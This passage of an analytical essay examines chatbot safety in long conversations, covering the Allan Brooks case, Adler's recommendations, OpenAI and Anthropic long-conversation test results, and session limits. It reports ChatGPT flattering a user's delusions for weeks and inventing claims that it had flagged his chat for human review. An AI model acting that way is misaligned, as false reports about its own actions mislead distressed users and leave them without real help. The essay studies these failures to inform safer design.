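The main argument for the reminder is that some users won't ask for help. Someone whose chatbot has been praising an imaginary discovery for weeks has little reason to request a more critical assistant. A reminder also benefits from being at the end of the latest message, and reminders slowed persona drift in the experiments by Leins and colleagues. Both arguments would still hold if Anthropic showed users the text, or at least a notice that Claude had received it.

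Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any comparison of long chats with and without the reminder. Its closest tests, on conversations about suicide and self-harm, ran without the system prompt, so they mainly show the effects of training. The size of the benefit and the harm to ordinary conversations are therefore unknown.

### The Allan Brooks case

Over almost a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. Steven Adler analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The transcripts run to more than a million words. Adler had led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, according to Santa Clara University.

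When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that ChatGPT had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, he asked for the report's status, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

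ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. The promises are clear cases of fabrication, like Claude's claims to have sent an email. They don't establish drift, because Adler's account doesn't show that ChatGPT had ever followed an instruction against such promises.

The sequence also resembles error propagation, because ChatGPT supported its first false promise with more invented details. Asking ChatGPT to confirm the promise could not show whether it was true, because ChatGPT had no record of OpenAI's systems to consult.

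Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the information it stored about him. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm, and received a general message about hallucination. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but got no better response.

Adler describes another distressed person who, like Brooks, believed such claims. This person, who died in April 2025, thought that ChatGPT was passing messages to OpenAI's executives.

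### Which of Adler's recommendations are prompt-level

Adler recommends changes to the chatbot, to the software around it and to the support team. Only some of them can work through text in the prompt:

| Recommendation | How a company could do it |
|---|---|
| Give the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features | Text in the system prompt |
| Make honesty about its abilities a principle of the product | System prompt or training |
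| Ask fewer follow-up questions | System prompt or training |
| Test regularly whether it describes its abilities honestly | Testing before and after release |
| Use classifiers to detect trouble | A separate program, which could trigger a reminder |
| Encourage users to start new chats | A notice in the app |
| Prepare support staff for users in crisis | Hiring and training people |

Of the recommendations, the feature list most directly addresses the false promises to Brooks. The list would also have to cover what the chatbot can't do, because a model could treat a missing entry as an oversight. A line such as "You cannot contact OpenAI or report a conversation, so give the user this support address" would have given ChatGPT instructions for answering Brooks.

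The Claude Opus 4.7 prompt contains a related rule, aimed mostly at the opposite mistake of wrongly claiming to lack an ability. Anthropic tells Claude to search for a suitable tool before saying that it lacks access to something. If a user asks Claude to send a message, writing a draft doesn't complete the task. Claude has to find a connected service that can send it, or else offer the draft for the user to send. This bases Claude's answer on a search result, which is more reliable than its impression of what it can do.

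Classifiers might have caught the problem weeks earlier. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. But a flag helps only if it leads to action, such as a correction in the prompt, a switch to another model or human review.

A new chat might not have ended Brooks's delusion, since he could have pasted the supposed discovery into it. But the model would have responded to the discovery without weeks of its own praise to imitate.

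### What OpenAI changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. Because this is drift from behaviour learned in training, repeating the system prompt would help only if the prompt also contained the relevant rule.

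OpenAI's main response was to retrain its models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The company also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

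More changes followed in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training to connect a harmless-looking request with earlier signs of danger. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI gives these improvements in the rate of safe responses:

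| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the original rates, but the reported improvement limits how high they could have been. If the 50% is a relative improvement, the earlier rate was at most 67%, because the new one can't exceed 100%. If it means percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, the earlier version failed at least a third of these tests, months after OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability on another set of difficult long conversations. Both results can be correct because they come from different tests, and the gap shows how much a reliability figure depends on which conversations a company chooses.

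The summaries carry information between conversations, so the gains within a single conversation probably came from the training. In more than 4,000 evaluations run by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained errors. An error could make ChatGPT needlessly suspicious in a later conversation. OpenAI limits how long it keeps the summaries, which should reduce this risk. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without them.

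All these figures come from OpenAI. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them. Outside evidence supports part of OpenAI's account. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT in its chat interface and found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions with ChatGPT-5 than with the older ChatGPT-4o. But even updated models showed substantial levels of bad behavior.

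The audit also found large differences between the chat interface and the API, the channel through which programs send text to a model. Researchers normally run automated tests through the API, so they can miss reminders that a company adds only in its consumer app. Conversations with almost the same average score could also develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average may hide that a chatbot starts well and ends badly.

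### Tests of long conversations by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has published scores for conversations that had already gone on for some time. In tests from late 2025, Anthropic had its models respond to simulated users over several turns. It also had them continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. The new model read the older model's replies as its own. These are the rates of appropriate responses, as percentages:

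| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations over several turns | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36 | 73 | 91 |

Anthropic explains that continuing a conversation is harder because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. This fits with VerIFY, where models imitated earlier replies that broke an instruction. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is strong evidence that training can make a model better at recovering from a bad conversation history without a reminder.

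The results for sycophancy were much worse. When Anthropic had models continue a broad set of older conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for sycophancy, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasized pushback, which users could find excessive. As in the dispute over the reminder, a model that corrects flattery more readily is also more likely to seem cold.

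In 2026, Anthropic also used the system prompt to fix weaknesses in newer models. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the models' safety, that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Updates to the Claude app's system prompt largely dealt with these problems and with some weaknesses in child safety. So written instructions can make a practical difference even after extensive training, though this doesn't establish how long the effect lasts in a conversation. A developer who uses the same model through the API without that system prompt may not get the same protection.

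OpenAI now tests long conversations with a simulated user who adapts to the model's answers. It introduced these tests, which cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, according to its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They can show whether a bad answer leads to worse ones later, which older tests couldn't do because the earlier messages were fixed. The July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 includes the same kind of test and covers hallucinations in a separate section. A test could combine the two by having the simulated user ask ChatGPT to report a conversation, as Brooks did, and counting the false promises.

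### Limiting and interrupting long chats

The simplest way to prevent problems in long conversations is to limit their length. Microsoft did this in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot had sent users hostile messages or declarations of love in long sessions. It limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It began raising the limits within days.

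A cap like this forces a restart whether or not the conversation has gone wrong, so it also cuts off useful work. Some failures can also occur within five turns. In HalluHard, fabrication rose within three turns in law, research and medicine.

Companies now mostly interrupt long chats without ending them. OpenAI says ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. Claude's app shows a banner with crisis resources when a classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, regardless of the chat's length. Both messages are for the user and leave the conversation history unchanged, including any false claims in it.

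Some Claude models can also end a chat. Anthropic introduced this ability mainly for persistent abuse or harmful requests, not to limit length, and Claude is to use it only as a last resort. Claude is not to use it when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. According to the rules Fable 5.1 described to Willison, Claude must first try several times to redirect the conversation and then give a clear warning. It can also end a chat at the user's request. A friendly conversation like the one that misled Brooks would not meet the conditions for abuse, however long it lasted.
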